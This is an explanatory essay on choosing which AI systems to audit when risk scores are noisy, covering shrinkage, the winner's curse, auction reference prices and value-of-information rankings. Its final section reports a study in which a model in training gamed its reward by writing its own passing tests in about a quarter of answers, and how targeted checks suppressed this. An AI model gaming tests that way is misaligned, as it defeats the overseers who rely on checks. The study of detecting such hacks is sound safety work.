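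The raw ranking does equally well at 75, but only by luck. It happens to favour uncertain systems, as a search for rare extremes should. The auditor therefore has to decide what counts as a miss before choosing how to rank systems, even without considering what an audit of an uncertain system might reveal.

Better background information can also help the neglected group. If an auditor can predict each system's risk from features such as the tools it can use or its previous version's audit results, the auditor can shrink the system's score towards that prediction instead of the group mean. Fay and Herriot used this method in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. The formula stays the same, except that τ² now measures how much true risks vary around the predictions.

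If features explained half of the variance in true risk in the 100-system example, the reliabilities would fall to 0.67 and 0.11. A roughly tested system with a predicted risk of 65 and a score of 60 would get a corrected score of 64.4, enough for an audit. The twenty roughly tested systems would receive about 1.3 of the ten audits, and the average true risk of the ten audited systems would rise to 65.5.

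### Why good estimates can give poor selections

If the prior is right, selecting by corrected score gives the selected group the highest expected total risk. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compound Selection Decisions* that a wrong prior can produce accurate estimates and still lead to poor selections. Most methods fit the prior to make the estimates accurate across the whole group, but usually only errors near the cutoff affect the selection.

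In their version of the problem, selecting unit i has a benefit μᵢ and a cost kᵢ, and the aim is to maximise the total of μᵢ − kᵢ over the selected units. For an auditor, k would be the level of true risk at which an audit is just worth its cost. A simple way to judge a selection rule is to add up score − k for the units it selects, but the winner's curse makes that total too high.

Chen and colleagues' method, ASSURE, corrects the total without using a prior. One version is equivalent to splitting each score s into two, with the help of a random number Q drawn from a standard bell curve:

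score₁ = s + σhQ  
score₂ = s − σQ/h

If the noise follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, the errors in the two new scores are independent, so auditors can select units with the first score and measure the benefit with the second without the winner's curse. A small h keeps the first score close to the original. ASSURE averages over all possible values of Q, then searches a set of rules for the one with the highest estimated payoff. Chen and colleagues recommend a version that replaces the bell curve with another smoothing function to reduce the estimate's bias.

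In a simulation of 1,500 units, the average true value depended on the noise in a complicated way, but all the methods used a prior that wrongly treated this relationship as a straight line. On a scale where selecting every unit with a positive score rates 0 and the best rule available under that prior rates 1, standard empirical Bayes scored about 0.35 and ASSURE scored 0.86. ASSURE made better selections even though its implied estimates of the true values were less accurate.

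The application closest to an audit was choosing which of 108 large American employers to investigate further for racial discrimination. Researchers had sent fictitious applications to about 125 job listings per firm and compared the callback rates for white and Black applicants. Chen and colleagues set each rule's threshold using three waves of the experiment and measured its payoff on the other two, over ten splits. Ordinary shrinkage, with a bell-curve prior, had a 39% lower payoff than a more flexible empirical Bayes model. Setting its threshold with ASSURE reduced the shortfall to 25%. The true gaps may be skewed, with a few firms far above the rest, in which case a bell-curve prior shrinks the worst firms' estimates too much.

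Another application selected neighbourhoods with high economic mobility to recommend to low-income families. ASSURE helped when the prior was crude but made little difference when the prior was flexible, so an auditor with a good model of risk may gain little from ASSURE. Its theoretical guarantees concern large numbers of units, and Chen and colleagues did not apply it to AI systems.

They also examined 331 experiments at Netflix, where the usual rule is to adopt a new feature only if its estimated effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If adoption costs nothing, the best threshold according to ASSURE was near zero. The usual rule made sense only if adoption cost about twice the median estimated effect. An institute that refuses to audit a system until its score is statistically significant similarly assumes that audits are expensive compared with the harm they might find.

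### When a correction changes the choice

People use "winner's curse" for several different errors. Suppose the chosen system has a score of 70 and a true risk of 60, while the riskiest system has a true risk of 65. The score is 10 points above the chosen system's true risk and 5 points above the highest true risk. Regret, the loss from choosing the wrong system, is the difference between these two errors, or 5 points. Berman and colleagues show that this relationship always holds, and that a method that reduces one error may not reduce another.

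They simulated experiments with two versions of a product and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each set-up 20,000 times. When the versions were equally good, the best way to remove bias was to split the data, using one part to choose the winner and another to measure it. When one version was much better, the uncorrected average was best. But picking the version with the highest raw average gave the lowest regret whenever the versions differed at all. Splitting the data made mistaken choices more likely because each choice used only half of the participants. The raw average also had the lowest regret in simulations based on a commercial testing platform, with up to ten versions and 5,700 visitors.

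In all these experiments, the versions had equal numbers of participants, so shrinkage could do little to improve their order. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, simulated unequal noise using 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. The two groups were equally effective on average, but the estimates had a reliability of 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, as in the 100-system example. The raw ranking put a speculative charity first 93% of the time. In the choice between the highest-scoring charity of each kind, the raw estimates were right about 30% of the time and the corrected estimates about 75%.

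A correction can also change decisions when all the scores are equally noisy, if the auditor compares them with a fixed level. Suppose all 100 systems get the good test and the auditor examines every system that scores above 65. On average, 6.7 systems have a true risk above 65, but nine raw scores and fewer than five corrected scores exceed that level. The counts differ because raw scores are more spread out than true risks, while corrected scores are less spread out. The auditor should estimate the true number by adding up each system's chance that its true risk exceeds 65.

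### Reporting the risk of the chosen systems

An auditor may want to estimate how dangerous the chosen systems are without relying on a prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) provides estimates and confidence intervals that do this. Given which option won, the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. With independent bell-curve noise, the method finds the true risk that would make the observed score the median of all scores higher than the runner-up's.

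Suppose the winner scored 70 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If the runner-up scored 60, the estimate is 69.8. If the runner-up scored 69, the estimate falls to about 54, because a narrow win is weak evidence that the winner is really so risky. Confidence intervals can become extremely wide in such close cases, so Andrews and colleagues also proposed a hybrid method, which limits the width by using an interval that covers all the candidates at once.

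Berman and colleagues found that the hybrid worked well when the gaps between options were moderate, though its intervals were often wider than necessary. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that the method requires normally distributed noise whose correlations are known or can be estimated, and that it still applies some correction even when the winner is far ahead.

An institute that audits ten systems needs a confidence interval for each. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) provides intervals that cover the true value at the promised rate whichever set of systems is selected. This is stricter than correct coverage on average across all the sets that might have been selected, since an average can hide poor coverage for some of them. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) offers similar corrections for low-ranked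 units, whose estimates tend to be too low. An institute could use these corrections before it tells the public that the systems it left unaudited are safe.

These methods make reports more accurate, but to rank systems with unequal noise, the auditor still needs some view of how true risks vary.

### Can auditors trust the prior?

With few systems, the scores may not contain enough information to estimate the prior. If an auditor gave only ten systems the rough test, the five steps would estimate the variance of true risk as zero nearly 40% of the time. Every corrected score would then equal the group mean, so the scores could not rank the systems. With the good test, ten systems would almost never produce a zero estimate, but the estimated reliability would still often be as low as 0.6 or as high as 0.9. Results from earlier rounds of testing would help estimate the prior if the systems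 were similar.

Noise may also be related to risk. A developer with something to hide might allow only a short test, so the most dangerous systems would have the noisiest scores. Or the auditor might test suspicious systems for longer, which would have the opposite effect. The flexible priors that Chen and colleagues discuss let both the average and the spread of true values vary with the standard error.

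The most damaging mistake in the 100-system example would be to wrongly assume that the two groups are equally risky. If the twenty roughly tested systems had a mean true risk of 60, they should receive about 4.6 of the ten audits, not 0.2. The auditor could not easily detect this difference from the scores, because the average of the twenty rough scores has a standard error of 5 points. A real difference of 10 points might appear as 20 or as zero.

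The shape of the prior matters most for extreme scores. If the true risks had the same mean and standard deviation but followed a double-exponential curve, which has longer tails, a score of 100 on the good test would shrink to about 96 instead of 90. If the noise had long tails, extreme scores would need more correction. A hundred scores include too few extreme ones to show whether long tails in the true risks or in the noise produced them.

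### The dispute among effective altruists

These problems are worst when nobody can check the true values. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, have debated whether the winner's curse undermines their priorities. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because the spreads of true values and of errors are hard to estimate. It relies instead on close scrutiny and on discounts for weak evidence, such as multiplying the estimated effect of deworming programmes by 0.13. Also correcting for the curse could count the same doubt twice. titotal still suspects that GiveWell favours uncertain charities, because one charity can remain more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny.

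titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, extended the argument to threats that might wipe out humanity. The model contains 100 threats whose true probabilities follow a power law, in which a tenfold increase in probability makes a threat 100 times rarer in density. Each estimate is typically wrong by up to two orders of magnitude in either direction. In the median simulation, the top estimate was 60,000 times too high. In another version, half the threats had errors of about one order of magnitude and half had errors of about two. The top threat in the more uncertain half looked 175 times more dangerous than the top threat in the other half, but was actually about four times less dangerous.

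The commenter dan.pandori replied that the parameters explained the result, because the true probabilities covered only about two orders of magnitude while the errors covered eight. When titotal reran the model with smaller errors and more varied threats, whose true probabilities covered seven orders of magnitude, the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold.

The formula for this case shows why they could not settle the matter. If α is the exponent of the power law and d is the standard deviation of the errors in orders of magnitude, the best estimate lies below the raw one by about

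2.3 × (α − 1) × d² orders of magnitude

as long as the result stays well above the smallest threat in the model. In titotal's second run, α and d were both 1.5, so the correction is 2.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 400. In the original run both were 2, and the formula gives 9.2 orders of magnitude. That would take even a threat estimated at 1 in 100 below the model's minimum, so its corrected value ends up near the bottom of the range. The size of the correction depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can measure directly, and titotal concedes that the power law is the likeliest source of error.

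Other commenters questioned whether any suitable prior exists. Jim Buhler pointed out that a new health programme probably resembles the many that researchers have already measured, but he saw no reason to expect work on existential risk to have a similar value. Jack_S objected that the model leaves out almost all high-probability threats by assumption and has no way for evidence to change the estimates. He also argued that several people had independently identified the danger from AI. titotal had suggested that early overestimates spread through a close-knit community, in which case agreement between its members would be weak evidence.

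Unlike people who estimate the risk of extinction, AI auditors can test their priors against the results of deep audits. A deep audit measures a system's true risk much more accurately, and if the prior is right, the audit results should on average match the corrected scores, even for systems chosen because they scored high. If the roughly tested systems consistently turn out worse than their corrected scores, the auditor should raise the prior mean for that group and rank the remaining systems again. But that group gets only 0.2 audits per round, so the evidence would take years to arrive unless the auditor set aside some audits for the group.

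## What can reference prices correct?

In the examples so far, every audit has cost the same. When prices differ, an auditor with a fixed budget has to compare a cheap audit of one system with an expensive audit of another, without knowing exactly what either is worth. Buyers and sellers in financial auctions face a similar problem. One solution is to divide each bid by a reference price, an estimate of what the item is worth, and rank all the bids in one list. This works well if the estimates are accurate, but if they are noisy, the winner's curse returns, because the apparent bargains tend to be the items whose worth the buyer has overestimated. Economists have shown in laboratory auctions that a seller can undo much of this damage by using the bids to revise the estimates.

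### Comparing bids for unlike items

*A “Reference Price Auction” to Buy or Sell Different Assets Simultaneously* (Armantier, 2013) explains why a buyer of several different assets can't simply accept the lowest bids. In the paper's example, a buyer has $100 and cannot tell two assets apart. One bidder owns two units of asset A, worth $20 each, and another owns two units of asset B, worth $80 each. Both bidders know these values. The owner of B won't sell for less than $80, so the owner of A can safely ask for $50 per unit. The buyer then pays $100 for two units of A, which are worth $40 in total.

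Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the offers a buyer finds most attractive come disproportionately from the owners of the worst items. It also happens in larger markets. Ausubel and Cramton (2008), in *A Troubled Asset Reverse Auction*, considered assets with true values spread evenly between zero and 75 cents per dollar of face value. If the auction price is 30 cents, only owners of assets worth less than that will sell, so the buyer pays 30 cents for assets worth 15 cents on average.

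The buyer could instead hold a separate auction for each asset. But some assets have very few owners, and a sole owner has no reason to lower the price. A reference price auction keeps all the bidders in competition while allowing for differences in value:

1. The buyer estimates the worth of each item, which becomes its reference price.
2. The buyer divides every bid by the reference price of the item offered.
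3. The buyer ranks the resulting ratios in one list, from lowest to highest.
4. The buyer accepts bids from the top of the list until the budget runs out.

With accurate reference prices of $20 for asset A and $80 for asset B, the $50 bid for A has a ratio of 2.5, while an $80 bid for B has a ratio of 1. The owner of A would have to lower the bid to about $20 to compete.

A seller uses the same method but accepts the highest ratios first. *Endogenous reference price auctions for a diverse set of commodities* (Armantier and Holt, 2023) describes a seller who has to raise a minimum sum and accepts even poor bids until that sum is reached. The seller then accepts more bids, up to a maximum sum, but only those that exceed the reference price.

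### The 2008 plan to buy troubled assets

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury proposed spending $700 billion on troubled assets, many of them linked to mortgages. According to Armantier and Holt, the Treasury considered a single pooled auction and a set of separate auctions before settling on reference prices. Armantier, Holt and Charles Plott disclose in *A Procurement Auction for Toxic Assets with Asymmetric Information* (2013) that they were on the team that designed the auction.

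Ausubel and Cramton doubted that the Treasury could set accurate reference prices. The markets for these assets had largely shut down, which was the reason for buying them, and the few recent sales were probably misleading. They warned that if the reference prices were inaccurate, the Treasury would buy the assets worth least relative to those prices, which is another form of adverse selection. They therefore suggested first holding separate auctions for the assets with many owners. The Treasury could then estimate how the auction prices depended on the assets' characteristics and use this to set reference prices for the rest.

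The Treasury never ran the auction. Phillip Swagel, then a Treasury official, wrote in an account quoted by The New Republic that the auctions were essentially ready by late October. But Swagel writes in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that the Treasury had turned to injecting capital into banks as the crisis deepened. It suspended the auction shortly before the presidential election, according to *A Reverse Auction for Toxic Assets* (Armantier, Holt and Plott, 2010). The three economists kept testing the design in the laboratory.

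### What inaccurate reference prices cost

Armantier, Holt and Plott ran four experiments, each with eight auctions, in which paid volunteers sold assets to a buyer with a fixed budget. They mainly measured the value of the assets the buyer got per dollar spent, and this value could not exceed $1. In the first experiment, the buyer pooled all the assets, took the lowest bids and got 76 cents of value per dollar. In the second, the buyer used perfectly accurate reference prices and got 94 cents.

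In the other two experiments, the buyer made large mistakes in setting the reference prices, and everyone knew it. The bidders saw the prices before the auction in one experiment and only afterwards in the other. Armantier reports results between 76 and 94 cents in both. Keeping the prices secret didn't help, because announcing them created enough competition to offset the temptation to exploit the mistakes.

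In the abstract of *A Procurement Auction for Toxic Assets with Asymmetric Information*, Armantier, Holt and Plott call the design tested in these experiments effective "even with inaccurate reference prices". Ten years later, Armantier and Holt cited the same experiments as evidence that noisy estimates can do substantial harm. The data support the first claim if the alternative is a pooled auction, but they also show that inaccuracy cost up to 18 cents per dollar compared with accurate prices.

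A pooled auction is a weak baseline, however, because it ignores differences in value. An institute would be following the same rule if it bought the cheapest audits on offer, whichever systems they covered. Doing better than a pooled auction shows only that using poor estimates of value can be better than using none.

### Using the bids to correct the estimates

If bidders know something about what an item is worth, their bids contain information that the seller lacks. Armantier and Holt's "endogenous" reference price, so called because it depends on the auction itself, is halfway between the seller's estimate and the median bid:

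reference price = ½ × seller's estimate + ½ × median bid

In their worked example, the seller has three units each of two commodities, worth $55 and $39 per unit, but believes that both are worth $47. Three bidders who want the first commodity each bid $48, just above the reference price. They win all three units, so the seller gets $48 each for units worth $55. The seller could have inferred from the average bids, $48 for the first commodity and $39 for the second, that the two were not equally valuable. Reference prices that account for the bids bring the result close to what accurate prices would achieve.

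Armantier and Holt tested the idea with 120 people in groups of four. Each group took part in twelve auctions, bidding on four commodities. The seller's true value for each commodity was between $20 and $80 per unit, and each bidder's own value was within $10 of it. When the seller had only a noisy estimate, that estimate was within $15 of the true value.

In six groups, the seller used the true values as reference prices. In another six, the seller used the noisy estimates, and in six more, the seller averaged the noisy estimates with the median bids. These 72 people weren't told which kind of seller they faced. The other 48 bid under one of the last two methods after hearing how it worked. Every group saw the same sequence of random values, so the auctions were comparable.

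| Reference prices | Seller's profit per auction | Allocative efficiency | Total surplus | Average error in reference price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | $60.70 | 85.4% | $186.10 | 0% |
| Noisy estimates | −$47.50 | 59.2% | $111.70 | 17.6% |
| Estimates averaged with median bids | $16.20 | 79.2% | $157.50 | 5.8% |

Allocative efficiency is 0% if the seller accepts bids at random and 100% if the units go to the bidders who value them most relative to their true worth. Total surplus is the combined profit of the seller and the bidders.

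Noisy estimates turned the seller's profit into a loss. Averaging them with the median bids recovered about 59% of the lost profit, 76% of the lost efficiency and 62% of the lost surplus. All three improvements were statistically significant. People bid similarly under all three methods, so most of the gain must have come from the more accurate reference prices.

The equal weights were a simple choice, and Armantier and Holt calculated that other weights would earn the seller more. If everyone bid as theory predicts, the seller would earn $19.40 per auction with equal weights and $25.00 with two-thirds of the weight on the median bid. The median is a biased guide because people bid less than an item is worth to them, about a tenth less in theory. A seller who learned the size of this gap from past auctions and corrected for it would earn $43.20. Even a seller who could see the bidders' true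 values would earn only $47.70, while one who knew the commodities' true worth would earn $63.20.

The bias lowers all the reference prices by a similar percentage, so it has little effect on the order of the bids. It probably hurts the seller mainly after the seller has raised the minimum sum, when any bid above the reference price is acceptable and some bids that are too low get accepted. An institute would have the same problem if it bought every audit priced below its reference value, but not if it ranked audits and spent a fixed budget.

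### A case where the reference price measured the wrong thing

A reference price should estimate what an item is worth to the buyer. *Testbed Experiments for Improving the Cost-Effectiveness of the Conservation Reserve Program* (Cramton, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2018) used reference prices differently. The programme pays American farmers to take environmentally sensitive land out of production. In each laboratory auction, 16 bidders had one parcel of land each, and a buyer wanted eight. Ideally, the buyer would buy the eight that cost their owners least to give up.

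The reference price was an estimate of the owner's cost. Dividing bids by it helped owners with medium costs compete against those with low costs, which was the opposite of what the buyer needed, although the scoring rule also penalized high estimated costs. The buyer obtained 88.3% of the eight cheapest parcels, compared with 93.2% when it set only a loose cap on each bid. When Cramton and colleagues replaced the estimated cost with the average bid of other people with similar estimated costs, the share rose to 91.7%. The amount the buyer paid above the eight lowest costs fell from 35.1% to 30.8%, partly because more people took part.

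Using other people's bids helped here too, but it didn't fully correct for a reference price that measured the wrong quantity. An institute would make a similar mistake if it divided each audit's price by the usual price for that type of audit. It would favour audits that were cheap for their type, regardless of what they were likely to find.

### Two audits and a second opinion

Nobody appears to have tested reference prices on AI audits, so applying them there is an inference from these auctions. Suppose an institute can afford only one of two audits. Each costs 80, and the institute measures value in the same units as cost. The first audit has an estimated value of 120 but a true value of 80. The second has an estimated value of 100, which is correct. The first has the lower ratio of cost to estimated value (0.67 against 0.80), so the institute buys it and gets a value of 80 instead of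 100.

Suppose the institute also asks several independent experts, who haven't seen its estimates, to judge what each audit would be worth. Their median judgements are 70 for the first audit and 100 for the second. Averaging these with the original estimates gives reference values of 95 and 100. The ratios become 0.84 and 0.80, so the institute buys the second audit.

The correction barely works, and only because the experts undervalued the first audit by 10. If their median had been exactly right, at 80, both reference values would have been 100 and the audits would have tied. Equal weights leave half of the institute's original error in place, and that half equals the difference in value between the audits. If an accurate expert median had two-thirds of the weight, the first audit's reference value would fall to about 93 and the second audit would rank higher.

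### How much weight to give the second opinion

Both this method and shrinkage average a noisy estimate with other information. In shrinkage the other information is the group mean, while here it is a separate judgement of the same item. If the two sources are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate average gives each source a weight in inverse proportion to the variance of its error:

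weight on the experts = σₑ²/(σₑ² + σₓ²)

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the error in the original estimate and σₓ is that of the experts' median. Equal weights are therefore right only when the two sources are equally precise. They still improve on the original estimate if the experts' error variance is less than three times as large as the estimate's. Beyond that, the second opinion makes things worse.

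The formula gives roughly the right answer for Armantier and Holt's auctions. The seller's estimates had errors with a standard deviation of about $8.70, compared with about $3.70 for the median of four bidders' values. With those errors, the formula would put 85% of the weight on the median value. Bids are lower than values, and counting that gap as extra error reduces the best weight to a little over 60%. Armantier and Holt calculated a best weight of around 70%. The experimenters gave the bidders much better information than they gave the seller. An institute would have to find out whether its outside experts know more than it does.

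Equal weights are especially unsuitable when some scores are much noisier than others. Suppose a panel of experts also judges the risk of every system in the 100-system example. Its errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10, so it is less accurate than the good test but more accurate than the rough one.

| How the auditor ranks the systems | Audits in the roughly tested group | Average true risk of the ten |
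|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4.6 | 62.1 |
| Equal average of score and panel | 3.0 | 64.2 |
| Score with shrinkage, no panel | 0.2 | 64.8 |
| Score, panel and group mean, weighted by precision | 1.3 | 65.5 |

Averaging the scores equally with the panel's judgements is better than using raw scores, but worse than shrinking the scores without a panel. Equal averaging increases the typical error from 5 to 5.6 for the well-tested systems and reduces it from 20 to 11.2 for the others. The estimates for those other systems are still twice as noisy, and those systems fill too many of the top places. The panel helps more when the auditor weights each source by its precision and includes the group mean, as shrinkage does.

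### Why audit quotes are poor evidence of danger

The prices that audit firms quote mainly reflect the cost of the work, so they are a poor substitute for the panel, even though using them would be cheaper. A high quote may mean that the system is complicated or that the firm is busy, and neither is a reliable sign of danger. Armantier and Holt's seller could use bids because the bidders were buying the items for themselves, so their bids reflected what the items were worth.

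In the two-audit example, using the quotes of 80 in place of the experts' judgements would give reference values of 100 and 90, and the institute would still buy the wrong audit. In fact, if each audit has only one quote, averaging that quote into the reference value can never change the ranking. For a quote c and an estimated value v, the new ratio is

c/(½v + ½c) = 2/(1 + v/c)

which puts audits in the same order as c/v. Several quotes for each audit could change the order, but the change would be an improvement only if the quotes contained information about the audits' value.

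Paying firms partly for the serious problems they find would give them a reason to reveal how many they expect, because a firm that expected many could accept a lower fixed fee. But a low quote would then indicate a valuable audit, so Armantier and Holt's formula, which raises the reference value when quotes are high, would push the estimates in the wrong direction.

### Manipulating a known formula

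Bidders who know that the median bid affects the reference price may try to move that price. In the seller's auction, a bidder could submit several very low bids just to pull down the reference price and make a serious bid look more generous. Armantier and Holt looked for this in the groups that knew the formula. Only 0.2% of those groups' bids were more than 35% below the bidder's own value, and the seller did no worse than when the formula was secret. The average profit was $34.10 and efficiency was 80.2%.

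This is weak reassurance for audits because the evidence comes from 24 people who each earned around $35, plus a $10 attendance fee, in sessions of about an hour. A developer trying to keep a dangerous system from being examined would have far more at stake.

Simple changes to the formula can make manipulation harder. Armantier and Holt suggest taking the median of only each bidder's highest bid, so that token low bids have no effect. In simulations with honest bidding, the seller's average profit fell only from $104.90 to $101.60, but its standard deviation rose from $67.30 to $90.20 because the median rested on fewer bids. Cramton and colleagues' method leaves a person's own bid out of the reference price used to judge that bid. An institute could likewise exclude a firm's opinion of an audit's value when evaluating that firm's quote, though this would not stop two firms from helping each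 other.

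## Is the riskiest system the one most worth auditing?

The two-audit example took the value of each audit as given, but in practice an institute has to work it out. An audit, like advice on whether to release a system, helps only if its result could change the decision. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision across all the results the audit might produce, and the audit is worth buying only if this value exceeds its cost. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies the same test to language models, where better measurements of quality matter only if they change a deployment valuable enough to justify the expense.

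The systems most worth auditing are therefore those the institute could easily be making the wrong decision about, which are often not the riskiest.

### Two systems with the same corrected score

Suppose an institute restricts every system whose true risk it expects to exceed 65. The loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the system's true risk and 65, so failing to restrict a system with a true risk of 70 is a loss of 5, and so is restricting a system with a true risk of 60. Two systems from the 100-system example have a corrected score of 60. One had the good test, which leaves uncertainty with a standard deviation of 4.5, and the other had the rough test, which leaves 8.9.

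Without an audit, the institute would leave both systems alone. A perfect audit changes that decision only if it reveals a true risk above 65, and the gain is then the excess over 65. Let m be the corrected score, u the remaining uncertainty and t the threshold for action. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected gain is

value = u × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], where z = |t − m|/u

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z.

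| Step | Good test | Rough test |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty, u | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Distance to the threshold, z | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Height of the curve, φ(z) | 0.214 | 0.341 |
| Chance that true risk exceeds 65, 1 − Φ(z) | 13% | 29% |
| Quantity in square brackets | 0.066 | 0.180 |
| Value of a perfect audit | 0.30 | 1.61 |

Auditing the roughly tested system is worth more than five times as much as auditing the other. The roughly tested system is about twice as likely to exceed the threshold, and if it does, the average excess is 5.6 points instead of 2.2.

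These two systems rank equally after shrinkage, but in other cases ranking by corrected score reverses the order given by audit value. A roughly tested system with a corrected score of 55 has an audit value of 0.59, twice that of the well-tested system at 60. A well-tested system with a corrected score of 74 looks far more dangerous than either, but its audit value is only about 0.04, because the institute will restrict it anyway and an audit is very unlikely to show that it shouldn't.

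Real audits also contain errors, which widen the gap. If those errors had a standard deviation of 5, the audit's value would be 0.06 for the well-tested system and 1.23 for the other. The well-tested system's score is already about as accurate as the audit, so a second measurement would rarely move the estimate past 65.

### Shrink first, then allocate

An institute can rank all 100 systems this way and audit the ten with the highest values. The last column of the table shows the total expected loss that ten perfect audits would prevent. Auditing all 100 would prevent 15.5.

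| Ranking used to choose ten systems | Audits in the roughly tested group | Average true risk of the ten | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4.6 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| Corrected score | 0.2 | 64.8 | 8.5 |
| Value of information | 3.3 | 61.8 | 10.1 |

The value-of-information ranking finds the least risk per audit but prevents the most loss. The raw ranking narrowly beats the corrected one here, again because it happens to place uncertain systems higher.

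This doesn't make shrinkage a mistake. The formula needs a corrected score and a measure of the remaining uncertainty, and shrinkage supplies both. An institute that took the roughly tested system's raw score of 100 at face value would restrict the system at once and see no reason to audit it. The corrected score tells the institute what to do if it learns nothing more, and the value of information tells it where learning more would help. An institute can therefore proceed as follows:

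1. Shrink every score and record the uncertainty that remains.
2. Decide what to do about each system on present evidence.
3. Estimate how often an audit would change that decision, and how much the change would be worth.
4. Divide this value by the cost of the audit and start with the highest ratio.

When costs differ, the last step is only an approximation, because the next audit on the list may exceed the remaining budget.

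The result depends on how the institute weighs its mistakes. Suppose each point of undetected danger counts ten times as much as a point of needless restriction. The institute would then restrict the roughly tested system until it knew more, and an audit would be worth 6.6 because it might allow the institute to lift the restriction. Auditing the well-tested system would be worth 3.0, so auditing the roughly tested one would be worth about twice as much, down from more than five times.

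Whether the institute may act on a score without an audit matters even more. If the law allows restrictions only after a deep audit, every unaudited system stays in use. Auditing the well-tested system with a corrected score of 74 would then be worth about 9 instead of 0.04, because the institute could not restrict it otherwise. The riskiest systems would return to the top of the list, although the roughly tested group would still receive about 2.5 of the ten audits. An audit can also have benefits that the formula leaves out, such as showing a developer how to fix a fault or testing the prior.

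### Weitzman's rule for costly search

Economists have studied a similar problem since *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), which describes a searcher facing several closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

One of Weitzman's examples concerns two technologies for making the same product. Research on the first costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Research on the second costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, the first project alone is worth 55.5 and the second only 19.7. Yet starting with the second yields more on average, 56.3 compared with 55.9, because the first is needed only if the second fails and is still available then.

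Weitzman's general solution gives each box an index called a reservation price. Without discounting, the reservation price R of a box with reward V and opening cost c satisfies

E[max(V − R, 0)] = c

The searcher opens the boxes in descending order of R and stops when the best reward found exceeds the R of every closed box. The left side is the expected gain from opening the box for someone who already holds a reward of R. The formula for the value of an audit is the same, with the threshold in place of R. Spreading out the possible rewards raises R even if their average stays the same, so the rule favours boxes with more uncertain rewards.

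In Weitzman's model, the searcher keeps only one reward, whereas an institute benefits from every audit that corrects a decision. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, studied payoffs that depend on everything the searcher finds. They proved that their generalised rule can be optimal for all costs and probabilities only if the problem can be converted into one of Weitzman's form. If the decisions about different systems are independent, an institute does not need a search rule and can rank the audits by value and cost. Order matters when one audit changes the value of another, for instance because two systems use the same underlying model. Weitzman lists such correlations, parallel searches and fixed deadlines among the complications that his rule ignores.

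An institute can also act on a system without auditing it, whereas Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking its contents. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, removed this requirement and found that the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop may both change. Low outcomes, which don't affect Weitzman's index, then matter. If an institute was about to restrict a system, for example, an audit is useful when it finds that the system is safe.

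In *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) handle this with a second index, the backup price, which applies the same calculation to low outcomes. For an institute, an audit is worth its cost when the threshold for action lies between the two indices. If a perfect audit costs 0.30, that range is about 55 to 65 for the well-tested system and about 47 to 73 for the roughly tested one.

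Fisch and colleagues used these indices to decide which of several AI models should answer a question. A rough estimate of each model's performance was always available, and a more accurate one took more resources to get. In three sets of tests, their method chose about as well as a system that always used the accurate estimates, but it used far fewer of them. The tests measured the quality of answers and did not cover danger.

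### What a finding allows someone to do

Two recent AI experiments show how much the value of a check depends on what happens after it finds a problem. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, considered a company whose AI assistant produces more answers than people can check. They ranked each answer by

review value = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

where risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Their test set contained 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately altered to be wrong. A reviewer could check 144 answers, or 20%.

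Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value found almost the same number of errors. The risk ranking left 60.5% of the wrong answers unchecked, and the review-value ranking left 60.0%, the lowest share possible under any ranking. But the risk ranking selected only about 43 errors that could be corrected using the source documents, while the review-value ranking selected about 102. After those corrections, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking.

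Park and colleagues used no human reviewers and set the ease-of-correction figures by hand, from 1.00 for a wrong number to 0.09 for a claim that overstated its scope. Error type also largely determined which answers counted as correctable, so the result is partly built into the experiment. Raising the hand-set inputs by 0.2 removed the advantage.

The new ranking also has a drawback that would worry a safety institute. It left every overstated claim unchecked, and the severity-weighted share of unchecked errors rose from 55% to 67%. The main measure doesn't count the benefit of withholding a wrong answer that nobody can correct. An institute can restrict a system it can't repair, so it should count every useful response to a finding, not only repairs.

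In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) allocated checks while a model was still in training. The model wrote programs and earned rewards for passing a weak automated test. It had learned to cheat by supplying its own test, and did so in about a quarter of its answers. A stronger test could expose these hacks, but the budget covered only a third of the answers that passed the weak one.

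In this kind of training, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and each answer's reward counts relative to the rest of the group. A hack therefore has the most influence when few other answers pass. If a hack is the only passing answer, its relative reward is 3.75 on the training method's scale. If eight answers pass, each gets 0.97, and if 15 pass, each gets 0.25. For this reason, Li and colleagues checked the groups with the fewest passing answers first.

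They compared this rule with checking groups in random order, using the same penalty for a detected hack. Over three pairs of runs, the targeted checks nearly eliminated hacking within about ten training steps. With random checks, hacks made up 36% to 52% of answers in the last ten of 40 steps, compared with 53% in a run without checks. The targeted rule also used about half as many checks, because its budget shrank as hacking declined.

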